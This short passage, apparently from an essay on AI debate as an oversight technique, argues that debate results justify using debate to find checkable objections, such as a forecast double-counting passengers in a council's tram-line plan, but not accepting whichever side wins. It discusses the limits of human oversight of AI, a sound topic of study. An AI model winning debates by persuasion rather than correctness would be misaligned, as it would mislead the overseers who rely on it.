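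The hopeful results seem to justify using debate to find objections, but not accepting whichever side wins. Researchers could score these experiments only because they already knew the answers. A council can't know whether the correct side wins debates about its tram line as often as it wins debates about supersonic aircraft. But if one side says the forecast counts the same passengers twice, the council can check the forecast.
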